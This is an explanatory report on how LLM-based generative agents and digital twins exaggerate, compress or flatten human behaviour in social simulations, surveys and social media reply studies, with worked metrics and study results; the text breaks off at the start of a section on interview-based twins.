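# How Generative Agents Exaggerate and Distort Human Behaviour in Social Simulations

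## Generative agents, human baselines and the kinds of distortion

A generative agent is a simulated person whose words and choices come from a large language model. Researchers and companies use them to answer surveys, take part in experiments and post on artificial social networks, mostly because studying real people is slower and more expensive. The term comes from a 2023 paper about a small simulated town, but it now covers almost any setup in which a language model plays a person.

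Measuring how closely agents behave like people requires a human baseline, which is data from real people on the same task. Studies that make this comparison repeatedly find that agents often overstate conspicuous traits such as party or nationality. The agents' answers also vary across a population differently from people's answers, sometimes even when the averages are similar.

### What the agents consist of

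A large language model is a neural network trained on huge quantities of text until it can continue a passage plausibly. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) explain in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* that further training on instructions, sometimes with human feedback, gets the model to follow requests. The same model can produce a pharmacist's small talk or a voter's view on immigration, depending on the prompt, the text it receives.

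A persona prompt specifies whom the model should play. It may contain one demographic label, a paragraph of biography or the transcript of a long interview. Its wording also affects the output. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that prompts that signalled a group through a personal name, or that used an interview format, led to self-descriptions with fewer of the words that distinguish one group from others.

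A digital twin is an agent built from one real person's data and meant to answer as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built each twin by putting one person's answers to about 500 questions into a prompt of about 128,000 characters. Of these questions, 279 came from personality tests and only 14 covered demographics. The twins all use the same underlying model and differ only in their prompts.

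Older social simulations work from written rules. In Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, a resident moves away if too few neighbours belong to the resident's own group. Anyone can read that rule, change the threshold and run the model again. But somebody has to write a rule for every situation, which isn't feasible in an open-ended world. A language model fills in behaviour that nobody scripted, but its choices come from billions of numerical weights that nobody can read as a rule. Taillandier and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to tell which mechanism produced a result. Different mechanisms can always produce the same overall pattern, but with explicit rules a modeller can at least test the candidates one by one.

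### Memory, reflection and planning

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes a video-game town with 25 characters, all run by the model then behind ChatGPT. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and two busy days give a character more experiences than will fit. Most of the design deals with that problem.

Each character starts as a paragraph of description. The software splits the paragraph into phrases and stores each one as a memory. From then on, it records whatever the character does or perceives in the memory stream, a time-stamped list of plain sentences such as "The refrigerator is empty".

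When a character has to act, the program scores the stored memories and passes the highest scorers to the model. The score has these parts:

- **Recency** decays by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the program last retrieved the memory. The raw value falls to about 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week.
- **Importance** is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model itself outputs when the memory is stored. Cleaning a room got a 2, asking a crush out on a date an 8.
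- **Relevance** measures closeness in meaning to the current situation. The model turns both texts into vectors, and the program takes the cosine of the angle between them.

The program rescales each part to a range of 0 to 1 and adds the parts with equal weight, so an old but important event can rank above this morning's breakfast.

Agents that have only raw memories to draw on make shallow choices. When a user asked the character Klaus to pick one acquaintance to spend an hour with, he chose the dormitory neighbour he passed most often. Reflection corrects this. When the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a game day, the program gives the model the latest 100 memories and prompts it for high-level questions they could answer. The program then retrieves memories relevant to each question, prompts the model for insights, and stores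 these as new memories, which later reflections can build on. With reflections among his memories, Klaus chose Maria, who shares his interest in research.

Planning keeps behaviour coherent over hours. Without it, Klaus ate lunch at noon, again at half past twelve and again at one. The model first drafts the day in five to eight blocks, then divides these into hours and then into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. The plan also goes into the memory stream. At each time step, the model receives the newest observations and outputs whether the character should continue with the plan or react. If the character reacts, the model generates a new plan.

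To test the architecture, Park and colleagues had 100 people rank interview answers by how believable they were. The answers came from the full architecture, from versions with parts removed, and from crowd workers writing in character. This is a reasonable test for a game, but it supplies no human baseline, because there is no real Klaus whose behaviour could be compared with the agent's. Taillandier and colleagues use the term "Fluency Fallacy" for the failure to tell sound decisions from unsound ones when both come with fluent explanations. A slant in the model can also bias the simulation at many points, because the same model rates the memories, draws the insights and writes the plans, and its output then becomes part of the character's memory.

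### The scale of current systems

*SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform with 10.4 million searchable personas, most of them derived from real accounts on X and the Chinese network RedNote. Users can swap the population, the environment and the decision mechanism independently. The mechanism can be a rule, a language model or a mixture of the two.

One of its simulations covers Chicago, using 19,235 weighted households to represent about 2.65 million residents and making roughly 275,000 calls to the model over 15 rounds. Each call covers all households of the same type in the same census tract, and each household then draws its action from the result. In another simulation, of consumer confidence, the model answers for 5,000 households and a statistical procedure expands these to 250,000. Headline population sizes are therefore a poor guide to how many separate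 answers a model has produced.

In the Chicago run, Zhang and colleagues displaced 15 per cent of households at random and tested whether the city would return to its 2010 residential pattern. An index of Black–White segregation, which runs from 0 for an even mix to 1 for complete separation, recovered from 0.716 to 0.782, against a census value of 0.835. In a smaller test area, the index rose by 0.110 with race in the prompt but fell by 0.033 when race was removed. So the result depended on race, a salient feature (a trait or cue that stands out in the prompt). The household profiles already included preferred shares of own-group neighbours, taken from published sociology. Census data can confirm the citywide pattern but do not record why real families moved.

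Zhang and colleagues also replaced the rules in ten classic simulations with decisions made by language models. On a consistency scale from 0 to 1, the three models they tested averaged between 0.885 and 0.900, while reruns of the original rules averaged 0.911. The models were compared with the original rules, so the close match provides no evidence about human behaviour.

### Individuals, distributions and interactions

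A simulation can match people at one level and miss them at another.

To test agents individually, researchers pair each one with a real person and compare their answers. Peng and colleagues calculate accuracy by dividing the average distance between the two by the range of the scale and subtracting the result from 1. A twin that answers 6 where its human answered 5, on a scale from 1 to 7, scores 0.833. Twins can score well without capturing any differences between people. If people's answers spread evenly between 0 and 1 and every twin answers 0.5, average accuracy is 0.75. Peng and colleagues therefore also compute the correlation between twins and people, which would expose such a case. A simulation of the MeToo debate on Zhang and colleagues' platform shows a related problem. Agents matched the recorded stance of their real counterparts 96.8 per cent of the time but scored only 0.34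 on F1, a measure that also depends on getting the rarer stances right. This gap would be expected if nearly everybody held the same view and the agents seldom identified the exceptions.

At the level of the distribution, researchers compare the mean, the spread or the share of people choosing each option, without matching each agent to a person. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that most checked averages but fewer checked variance. Those that did check variance typically found it too low. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), ranking 22 questions by average answer gave similar results for simulated and real respondents (a correlation of 0.71), but the simulated respondents agreed with each other more than the real ones did.

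Agents can match a population's distribution of answers on every question and still get the relationships between answers wrong. Suppose half of a population favours a new tax, half favours a new dam, and the two opinions are unrelated. If half of the agents favour both and half favour neither, they match both percentages, but their opinions are perfectly correlated. This is a structural distortion, an error in how answers vary, relate to each other or spread between agents, which correct averages can hide. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) notes that scoring individuals question by question does not reliably catch it either ("silicon sample" is a common name for a simulated survey sample). *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) concludes that matching country means is evidence about the ordering of countries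 but not about variation within them.

Interaction adds errors that surveys of isolated agents cannot reveal. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) show this in *Bias Cascade* with a small invented game. Two players each pick 0 or 1 at random, then pick again, and they succeed if their second picks match. Player 1 always repeats the first pick. If player 2 cannot see player 1's first pick, player 2 also repeats their own, and the pair succeeds half the time. If player 2 can see it, a human player copies it and the pair always succeeds, while a simulated player picks the opposite and the pair never does. The treatment effect, meaning the change in the average response caused by an experimental change, is +1/2 for humans and −1/2 for agents. Researchers would miss this error if they checked only individual choices, because every player, human or simulated, picks 1 half the time in every round.

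According to Taillandier and colleagues, small errors may grow through cascades in larger groups. They may also cause all the agents to drift towards the model's default answer. That kind of error settles at a fixed size, so tests for instability don't detect it.

### Exaggeration, compression and flattening

Exaggeration means that a trait, a group difference or a treatment effect is larger among agents than among the people they represent. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) coined the term "generative exaggeration" for the amplification of salient traits. Compression means that answers vary less across individual agents than across individual people. Flattening means that groups of agents differ less from each other than the matching groups of people do. Usage varies in the literature. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and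 flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) uses "flatten" for a loss of variety within a group, which this report calls compression.

Each has clear examples. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared two simulated samples with the World Values Survey and found that opinions always varied less in the simulations than in the survey. On eight questions the standard deviation was 0.00 in both samples, meaning that all the agents in a sample gave the same answer. As an example of flattening, *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that groups whose human members differ substantially often yielded very similar agents.

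Agents can exaggerate or flatten a given group difference, but not both, and either distortion can occur alongside compression. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) notes that large replication projects found larger average effects among agents than among people, and that several other comparisons found lower variance among agents.

We can work out how the distortions combine by splitting the variance of a set of answers into a part between groups, which reflects how far apart the group means are, and a part within groups. Eta squared (η²) is the between-group share of the total variance. It runs from 0, where group membership accounts for none of the variation, to 1, where it accounts for all of it. With two groups of equal size, the between-group variance is the square of half the gap between their means.

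In this example, a human population with two equal groups answers a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and so do three invented agent populations. The overall average is 4 in each population.

| Population | Group means | Standard deviation within groups | Between-group variance | Within-group variance | Total standard deviation | η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.8 and 4.2 | 1.5 | 0.04 | 2.25 | 1.51 | 0.02 |
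| Agents A | 3.0 and 5.0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.12 | 0.80 |
| Agents B | 3.8 and 4.2 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Agents C | 3.9 and 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.04 |

Group membership explains hardly any of the variation among the people, as measured by η², the share of total variation that lies between groups. Agents A combine exaggeration with compression. The gap between their groups is five times the human gap, and η² reaches 0.80 even though total spread is lower. Agents B have exactly the human group means and show only compression, yet their η² is about eight times the human figure because the same small gap is larger relative to the reduced variation. Agents C are flattened, with half the human gap, but their η² is still about twice the human figure.

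A higher η² alone therefore cannot show that agents have widened the gap between two groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) defines its stereotyping index as the agents' η² minus the human η², so all three agent populations in the table would get a positive score. Distinguishing between them also requires the group means and the within-group spread.

A different problem is that common measures of the distance between two distributions can understate the loss of differences between countries. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) started from real survey answers and multiplied each country's deviation from the cross-country average by a number γ. Values below 1 flatten the differences between countries, values above 1 exaggerate them, and 0 gives every country identical answers. On the World Values Survey, the data with γ set to 0 were only 9.3 per cent as far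 from the human answers as the median language-model simulation, as measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure. A researcher who relied on that measure alone would therefore rate data with no national differences well above the typical simulation.

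## Agents replying in place of real social media users

Social media allow an unusually direct test of generative agents, because researchers can give an agent a post that a real person has already replied to and compare the two replies. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Jacopo Nudo and colleagues did this with tweets about the 2024 US presidential election. They released the paper in July 2025 and published it in the journal *Online Social Networks and Media* in January 2026.

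### One user, two prompts

Nudo and colleagues selected 1,186 X users who had each written at least 50 tweets from a public collection of 21 million interactions. The human baseline consists of 3,893 replies that these users wrote to other people's political tweets. For each reply, an agent received the same conversation and an instruction to reply in at most 100 characters.

Six models wrote the agents' replies, one large and one small from each of three developers: Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3), Mistral (models with 123 billion and 7 billion parameters) and DeepSeek (V3 and a small version of V2).

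Each model received two prompts, which Nudo and colleagues call "zero shot" and "few shot". The zero-shot prompt described the user only by a number for political leaning, and explained that −1 meant left-leaning, 0 neutral and +1 right-leaning. The few-shot prompt replaced the number with the user's name on X, their bio and 30 of their tweets, and told the model that the bio reflected the user's ideology and values.

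In one of the paper's examples, someone had tweeted that non-voters and anti-Biden protest voters should wake up before the country lost its democracy. The real user answered that people who voted for Biden would lose their rights. The agent, run by Gemma 3 with the user's bio and tweets, began with "Exactly!" and went on to attack "the radical left" and "Sleepy Joe". The reply took the user's political side and used the right sort of slogan, but it opened by agreeing with a tweet that the user was arguing against.

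### How a faithful agent would score

A classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, gives each tweet +1 for open support of Trump or the Republicans, −1 for open support of Biden, Harris or the Democrats, and 0 for neither. A user's leaning score is the average over 50 tweets. Nudo and colleagues count users above 0.25 as Republicans, users below −0.25 as Democrats and everyone in between as neutral.

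Ideological consistency measures how closely replies follow that label. The label C and the classifier's rating s of each reply can each be +1, 0 or −1. The loss for each reply is |C − s| / 2, and consistency is 1 minus the average loss. Suppose half of a Republican's real replies support the Republicans, 40 per cent are neutral and 10 per cent support the Democrats. The losses for these groups are 0, 0.5 and 1. Weighted by their shares, they average 0.3, so the person's consistency is 0.7. An agent that reproduced this mix would also score 0.7. An agent with 95 per cent pro-Republican replies and 5 per cent neutral ones would score 0.975, even though it resembled the person less.

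The scale works differently for neutral users. A partisan reply in either direction loses half a point, so their consistency can't fall below 0.5. For these users, a score lower than the human one indicates exaggeration.

Nudo and colleagues measured toxicity with Perspective API, an automatic rater that scores comments from 0 to 1 for rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion. They counted any comment scoring above 0.6 as toxic. They also gave each agent's reply a percentile, which is the share of the 30 tweets in its prompt that were no more toxic than the reply.

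If an agent wrote just like the user it replaces, its reply would be like a 31st tweet from that user. Each of the 31 tweets would be equally likely to be the most toxic, so the agent's reply should be more toxic than all 30 reference tweets only about once in 31 replies, or 3 per cent of the time. Over many replies, the percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 100 and average 50. This assumes that people are no ruder in these replies than in their other tweets. The percentiles of the real replies would help check this assumption, but Nudo and colleagues plot only those of the agents.

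Vocabulary diversity is the logarithm of the number of different words divided by the logarithm of the total number of words, with 1 added to both counts so the formula also works for very short texts. It equals 1 if no word repeats. It tends to fall as a text gets longer, so a fair comparison needs similar amounts of text.

Finally, for each hashtag and emoji, Nudo and colleagues divide the share of agents' replies that contain it by the share of human replies that do. They calculate this separately for pro-Democratic and pro-Republican replies. If the agents imitated humans faithfully, each ratio would be about 1.

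### More partisan with more context

The larger DeepSeek model took the Republican side in about 45 per cent of its replies for Republican users when given only a leaning score, and in 95 per cent with the bio and tweets. For neutral users, its share of neutral replies fell from 71 per cent to 13 per cent, which corresponds to a drop in consistency from roughly 0.86 to 0.57.

The agents took the correct side 95 per cent of the time, but the real users don't seem to have been that partisan in every reply. According to counts in the supplement, the classifier rated 48 per cent of all the human replies neutral. For DeepSeek V3, it rated 54 per cent neutral when the prompt gave only the leaning score, and under 8 per cent with the bio and tweets. By this measure, the prompt with much less information produced the more realistic population.

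The larger Gemini model is the main exception. It was already partisan when given only the score, with 30 per cent of its replies neutral. Adding the bio and tweets raised that share to 36 per cent, closer to the human figure. Nudo and colleagues judged that it reproduced the users' politics best when given their tweets, and that Mistral was the most faithful across the political spectrum when given only the score.

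The model with the most realistic politics was among the least realistic in toxicity. About 5 per cent of the human replies were toxic. When the prompt included only the users' leaning scores, every model wrote few toxic replies. When it included their tweets, toxicity rose, and both Google models exceeded the human rate.

For most of the models, the average percentile was above 50. The Google models' percentiles were spread fairly evenly, as they should be, except for a sharp peak at the very top, where only about one reply in 31 belongs. Mistral's formed a rough bell shape, with too few replies at either end. The larger Mistral and DeepSeek models also leaned towards the upper half. An agent can rank high on this measure without often being toxic in absolute terms, because if the user is mild-mannered, even a slightly irritable reply scores higher than most of the 30 tweets.

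### Words, emojis and hashtags

Small batches of agents' replies had a more varied vocabulary than small batches of human ones. In larger batches the human replies were more varied, because the agents kept using the same words as each other, so a reader who checked only a handful of replies would miss the difference. The pro-Republican replies allow a close comparison, since DeepSeek V3 (with bios and tweets) and the real users wrote almost the same amount. The people used 4,434 different words out of 11,550, and the agents used 3,671 out of 11,782. Vocabulary diversity, measured on a logarithmic scale, was 0.898 for the people and 0.876 for the agents, which means the people used about a fifth more distinct words.

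The excess of emojis and hashtags is much easier to see. The table shows the supplement's counts, summed across the three political groups. Each column covers about 3,700 to 3,900 replies per model, so the totals are roughly comparable.

| Writer | Emojis, leaning score only | Emojis, bio and tweets | Hashtags, leaning score only | Hashtags, bio and tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 1,239 | 1,239 | 97 | 97 |
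| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 582 | 2,698 | 905 | 279 |
| Gemma 3 | 424 | 4,517 | 1,525 | 1,065 |
| Mistral, large | 716 | 3,002 | 885 | 1,622 |
| Mistral, small | 8,188 | 10,941 | 2,916 | 2,870 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1,181 | 3,869 | 2,254 | 2,280 |
| DeepSeek V2, small | 1,909 | 4,216 | 2,130 | 2,370 |

(The hashtag counts run a little below the supplement's own percentages of replies with hashtags, so small differences mean nothing here.)

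Emoji use fits the claim that context leads to exaggeration. Four of the six models used fewer emojis than the real users when they had only the leaning score, and all six used at least twice as many once they had the bio and tweets. Hashtag use fits the claim less well, because every model overused hashtags with either prompt and Gemini's total fell by more than two thirds when it had the bio and tweets. Much of the overuse therefore came from the models rather than the material about the user. The results for the small Mistral model also show that relying on one measure can mislead. With bios and tweets, it came closest to human vocabulary diversity but used nearly nine times as many emojis as the real users.

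Agents can also underuse features of human replies. About 98 per cent of the human replies mentioned another account by name, compared with about 55 per cent of DeepSeek V3's replies when it was given bios and tweets. Such mentions are a routine feature of replies on X and carry no political meaning.

DeepSeek's agents used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as people did, and hashtags such as #MAGA and #kamalaharris2024 up to 10 to 15 times as often. They used a few partisan hashtags, including #oldmantrump, slightly less often than people did.

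The ratios for single hashtags are based on very few human cases. Real users wrote only 49 hashtags in 1,234 pro-Republican replies, so any one of them can have appeared only a few times. If a hashtag occurred in 2 of those replies and in 22 of DeepSeek's 1,130, the ratio would be 12. If one more person had used it, the ratio would be 8. The total of 2,280 hashtags against 97 is much firmer evidence of exaggeration than the ratio for any single hashtag.

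Nudo and colleagues also report that agents caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones, but which side the agents exaggerate more depends on the measure. DeepSeek's hashtag ratios lean slightly toward the reported pattern, while the totals show the opposite. Given bios and tweets, DeepSeek V3 used about 19 times as many hashtags per reply as real users did in pro-Democratic replies, and about 14 times as many in pro-Republican ones. For all six models, the ratio to real users was higher in pro-Democratic replies, for both hashtags and emojis. Given bios and tweets, all six also wrote between two and just over three times as many pro-Democratic replies as real users did, and fewer pro-Republican ones.

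### Limits of the election study

The two prompts differ in kind as well as in length. The analysis counts a user with a score of 0.3 as a Republican, but the first prompt describes values near 0 as neutral and values close to 1 as right-leaning. A model that received 0.3 and wrote a neutral reply would have followed its instructions reasonably well. This mismatch may explain some of the jump from 45 to 95 per cent. Weak models add to the problem. In one case, DeepSeek V2 described the task instead of writing a tweet.

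The tweets in the second prompt all came from the election collection, so users appeared to talk about nothing else. Nudo and colleagues acknowledge that using their general tweets might have led to different results. This matters most for the neutral users. The classifier counts a tweet as neutral unless it openly supports a side, so someone who complains about the border every day without naming a party could count as neutral. A model might correctly infer how this person votes. If the agent then stated that preference in reply after reply, it would exaggerate how openly the person takes sides, even though the preference itself was accurate.

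Automatic classifiers produced both the labels and the scores. Human replies are full of typos, sarcasm and half-finished thoughts, so a classifier may recognise partisanship more readily in a model's tidy sentences, which would inflate the gap. Hand-coding a few hundred human replies and a few hundred model replies would show by how much. The hashtag counts don't have this weakness.

The 100-character limit applied only to agents. A quarter of the human replies were longer than 127 characters, and it's harder to express a qualified view in less space. The study also covers only single replies by very active users in one country's election, and all six models date from early 2025 or before.

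Nudo and colleagues attribute the agents' exaggeration to training rather than prompt design. They think training gives extra weight to slogans and party labels, but they ran no experiment on training, and the two prompts they compared produced very different agents.

### Training models on real replies

Instead of prompting a model, which leaves it unchanged, researchers can fine-tune it by training it further on examples of the behaviour it should imitate. *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (Münker, Schwager and Rettinger, 2026), a paper for the European computational linguistics conference EACL, compared the two methods using political discussion on X in English and German from the first half of 2023. A small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, wrote posts as politicians on a given topic and replies as ordinary users whose earlier exchanges it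 could see.

Fine-tuning made the English replies much closer to the real ones. BLEU, a measure from 0 to 1 of how many word sequences two texts share, rose from 0.019 to 0.239. Prompted replies were on average 32 per cent longer than the real ones, while fine-tuned replies were 8 per cent shorter. The correlation between generated and real replies rose from 0.39 to 0.59 for sentiment and from 0.38 to 0.57 for offensiveness. German replies remained poor, with a BLEU of 0.021 after fine-tuning. Some of the German scores are hard to interpret because the sentiment and topic classifiers were built for English.

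Münker and colleagues conclude that researchers should validate agents in the setting where they intend to use them, and that prompting alone often isn't enough. However, their measures can't show whether the agents exaggerated, because the correlation would be perfect even if every agent's reply were more offensive than its human counterpart by the same amount.

They also trained a separate model to predict whether a user would reply to a post. Its F1 score was 0.97 in English and 0.70 in German. In half the test cases the user had replied to the post, and in the other half the collected data contained no comment from that user. Real users reply to very few of the posts they see, so a balanced test gives little idea of how often an agent would reply on a real feed.

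In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) tested which information about a user most helps an agent imitate that user's replies, using 650 users per language. They gave models with about 8 billion weights a generated biography of the user, up to 29 of the user's past replies with the posts that prompted them, both, or neither. They then measured the distance in meaning between the agent's reply and the real one, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2.

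For Llama 3.1 in English, the distance was 0.615 with no information about the user, 0.513 with the biography and 0.428 with past replies. With the biography alone, the replies were nearly five times too long. After fine-tuning on other users' replies, the distance was 0.418 with no information about the user and 0.397 with all the information. Most of the improvement came from learning how people write on X in general, rather than from information about the individual user.

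No model in this study scored above 0.083 BLEU in English, about a third of the EACL figure. Part of the difference may be because Schwager and colleagues tested only users absent from the training data, while the EACL study concentrated on the most active users in its collection.

Past replies improved the agents here, whereas past tweets made them more extreme in the election study. These results are compatible because each reply can move closer to its human counterpart while the replies as a whole shift in one direction, and an average distance doesn't measure direction. The agents also had different material to work from in the two studies, since a list of 30 tweets shows a model that a user is sometimes angry, but pairs of posts and replies also show what makes the user angry.

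### Telling agents' text from human text

Another approach is to train a classifier to distinguish the agents' text from that of real users. If it does no better than guessing, the two are alike in every respect it can detect. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, with nine openly available models that replied in place of users on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Each Bluesky "user" was a cluster of similar accounts.

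When the agents had only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The description made almost no difference. Ten examples of the user's own replies lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Even after further optimisation, accuracy was 70 to 80 per cent. A Llama model with 70 billion weights was no harder to spot than the 8-billion version, and models without instruction training were generally harder to spot than models with it.

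Toxicity was among the most useful clues for telling agents' text from real users' text on all three platforms. A feature can rank high because agents' text has too much of it or too little, so the ranking doesn't confirm that agents are too toxic. It also doesn't show whether agents overuse or underuse hashtags and emojis, which were strong clues on X.

Pagan and colleagues also found that the replies that sounded most human were further in meaning from what the real person had written. They had each model write 20 candidate replies, then selected one by its closeness in meaning to the real reply and one by how human a second classifier judged it to be. The two methods picked the same candidate only 5 to 10 per cent of the time, when chance alone would give 5 per cent. A simulation tuned to pass for human could therefore get worse at representing its users' views.

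*Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (Münker, Schwager and colleagues, 2026) is more informative about the direction of the differences. It compares 1,000 real replies in English and 1,000 in German with replies from Qwen3, an 8-billion-parameter model that was given three of the user's earlier exchanges. Prompted replies expressed positive emotions more often than human replies and had more complex sentences. A classifier that sorted texts into human, prompted and fine-tuned identified the prompted ones with F1 scores of 0.80 in English and 0.83 in German. Its scores for human and fine-tuned texts were lower, at 0.64 to 0.69, so fine-tuning made the agents harder to recognise but not undetectable.

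People are worse than classifiers at detecting generated text. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) concludes that language models can generate realistic discussions among several users. Its introduction describes an earlier test with GPT-3, in which participants identified generated conversations correctly 59 per cent of the time. Human judgements of plausibility are therefore weak evidence that an agent matches the person it represents in tone, vocabulary or politics.

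### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the election comparison with the same users and newer models. The closest political evidence comes from agents built on survey answers. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026), which used models including gpt-5.4-mini, found that such agents were already polarised before they had interacted with anyone.

Outside politics, newer models can err in the opposite direction. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used records of 2.12 million interactions by 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou over three months. Models including Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 were given a user's profile and history and had to predict the user's next action, such as a like, purchase, comment or message to customer service.

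The simulated users were too active, and they were too positive and polite, especially where real customers were dissatisfied. They were also too similar to each other. When Chen and colleagues represented each user's behaviour as a vector, the simulated users overlapped heavily, while the real ones were clearly separate. The simulation compressed the differences between users and shifted them all towards a cheerful average person. Giving the models more history didn't reliably help, since performance levelled off even when they could take in much longer records.

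In the election study, too, the models were milder than people until they saw the users' tweets. But the Kuaishou agents stayed polite even with long histories. The two studies differ in platform, language, models and task, so they can't show which of these differences makes an agent too angry or too nice. A researcher who has measured the error in one setting can't assume the same correction will work in another.

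## Digital twins answering the same questions as the people they copy

Replies on social media are hard to score because two people can express the same view in different words. Answers to survey questions with fixed options are easier to score because a digital twin and the person it copies choose from the same list.

Two large studies compared digital twins with the people they copy, and their results seem to disagree. Peng and colleagues found that twins given a person's answers to 500 questions were hardly more accurate than twins given 14 demographic facts. Another team found that interviews and survey answers made twins much more accurate and roughly halved most of the distortions it measured. Most of the disagreement is probably because the second study's test questions were much closer to what its prompts already contained.

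### Nineteen new studies with an existing panel

In *Database Report*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions. Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, online privacy, luxury goods and misinformation. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 of them took part in at least one. GPT-4.1, acting as each participant's digital twin, then filled in the same questionnaires. The researchers had registered 164 outcomes in advance, such as willingness to share a particular article.

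They compared the full twins with agents that had less information:

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Random answers score 0.629 on this distance-based measure of accuracy, so 0.748 is only 0.119 better than guessing. On a scale from 1 to 7, the full twins missed by about 1.5 points on average. The 500 answers reduced the error by less than a tenth of a point compared with a prompt that contained nothing about the person. The difference between the full twins and the demographic agents could easily be due to chance.

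The correlation is more encouraging, though still weak. Peng and colleagues calculated it across people, separately for each outcome, so it measures whether people who score higher than others have twins that score higher than other twins. An average of 0.20 is about as strong as the relationship between height and intelligence. (The agents without personal information score above zero because some questions came in several versions, and each agent got the same version as its human.)

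On a typical outcome, the twins' average differed from the human average by 0.35 human standard deviations. The researchers estimate that a survey of about ten real people would come equally close.

### Ranking people without matching them

The 500 answers improved the correlation but not the accuracy. For one outcome, how strongly people felt a lack of control, using the full data instead of demographics alone raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

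Peng and colleagues explain this with two imaginary people who have similar demographics. One answers 2 and the other 4. The demographic agents both answer 3, so each is off by one point. The full twins answer 3 and 5, so each is still off by one point, but they are in the right order. Such twins could help identify who is more likely to support a policy, even if they don't give a good estimate of how much anyone supports it.

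Giving twins a realistic variety of answers can also make them less accurate. The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and Peng and colleagues propose a human-like spread as a benchmark for better twins. If the human answers have variance σ², and twins have the same variance, the correct average and a correlation of 0.2 with their humans, the twins' average squared error is 2σ²(1 − 0.2), or 1.6σ². If every twin gave the average answer, the error would be only σ². With the correlation still at 0.2, the error is smallest, at 0.96σ², when the twins' standard deviation is a fifth of the humans'.

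When the available information predicts people poorly, good guesses about individuals will always vary less than those people's real answers. This compression still matters to anyone who wants to use the twins as a population, but adding variety without adding information would make the individual predictions worse.

### Five distortions and the tests for them

Peng and colleagues sort the twins' errors into five types. They registered the outcomes and basic performance measures in advance but looked for these patterns afterwards, so the patterns need confirmation on new data.

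Insufficient individuation means that twins' answers stay too close to the answer the model would give for anybody. Besides comparing spreads, the researchers measured the distance between answers as a share of the scale. The full twins' answers were on average 0.175 from those of the agents with no personal information, but 0.252 from those of the people they copied.

Stereotyping means a twin answers as its demographic group would, not as the person would. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people*, a press summary, gives the example of answering as an average woman rather than an individual one. The full twins were only 0.132 from the demographic agents, about half their distance from their humans. This makes sense if the person's other answers contain few clues to the new question, since the model can still fall back on the age, sex and party given in the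 prompt. In a study of surcharges, conservatives and their twins both supported price regulation less than liberals did, but the liberals' twins exaggerated their humans' support.

The distance test probably overstates stereotyping, though. The full twins and the demographic agents use the same model, so they share its errors. People also give slightly different answers from one day to the next, which no twin can predict. Even a good twin could therefore be closer to another agent than to the person it copies. The second study measured how close people come to their own earlier answers, which would be a useful comparison.

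To test for representation bias, Peng and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each twin's accuracy from the demographics of the person it copies, then varied one characteristic at a time. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views, and moderate religious habits.

The researchers identified ideological bias by checking whether the twins' errors leaned the same way in several studies. Compared with the humans' answers, the twins' answers more often described people as fair and trustworthy, and showed more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare. They also showed less concern about technology, including hiring algorithms and targeted advertising.

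Hyper-rationality means that agents know more or reason better than the people they stand for. Peng and colleagues tested for it with factual questions and well-known reasoning errors. The twins knew far more about surcharges than the people they copied. Unlike those people, they also did not show the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse option makes a similar but better one more popular. The researchers also count the twins' lack of a compromise effect (a preference for middle options) as evidence of hyper-rationality, but the people in the study didn't show that effect either.

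Twins can also show more bias than people when the experiment is famous. In a classic organ-donation scenario, the default option strongly influenced the twins but not the human participants. In a less familiar green-energy scenario, it influenced the humans but not the twins. This is probably because the model's training text included the classic result.

### Twins built from two-hour interviews

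Joon Sung Park, who also led the work on the simulated town, led the second study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). In 2024, an AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The team used the transcripts to build twins, first with GPT-4o and then, for the paper's 2026 revision, with Claude Opus 5.5.
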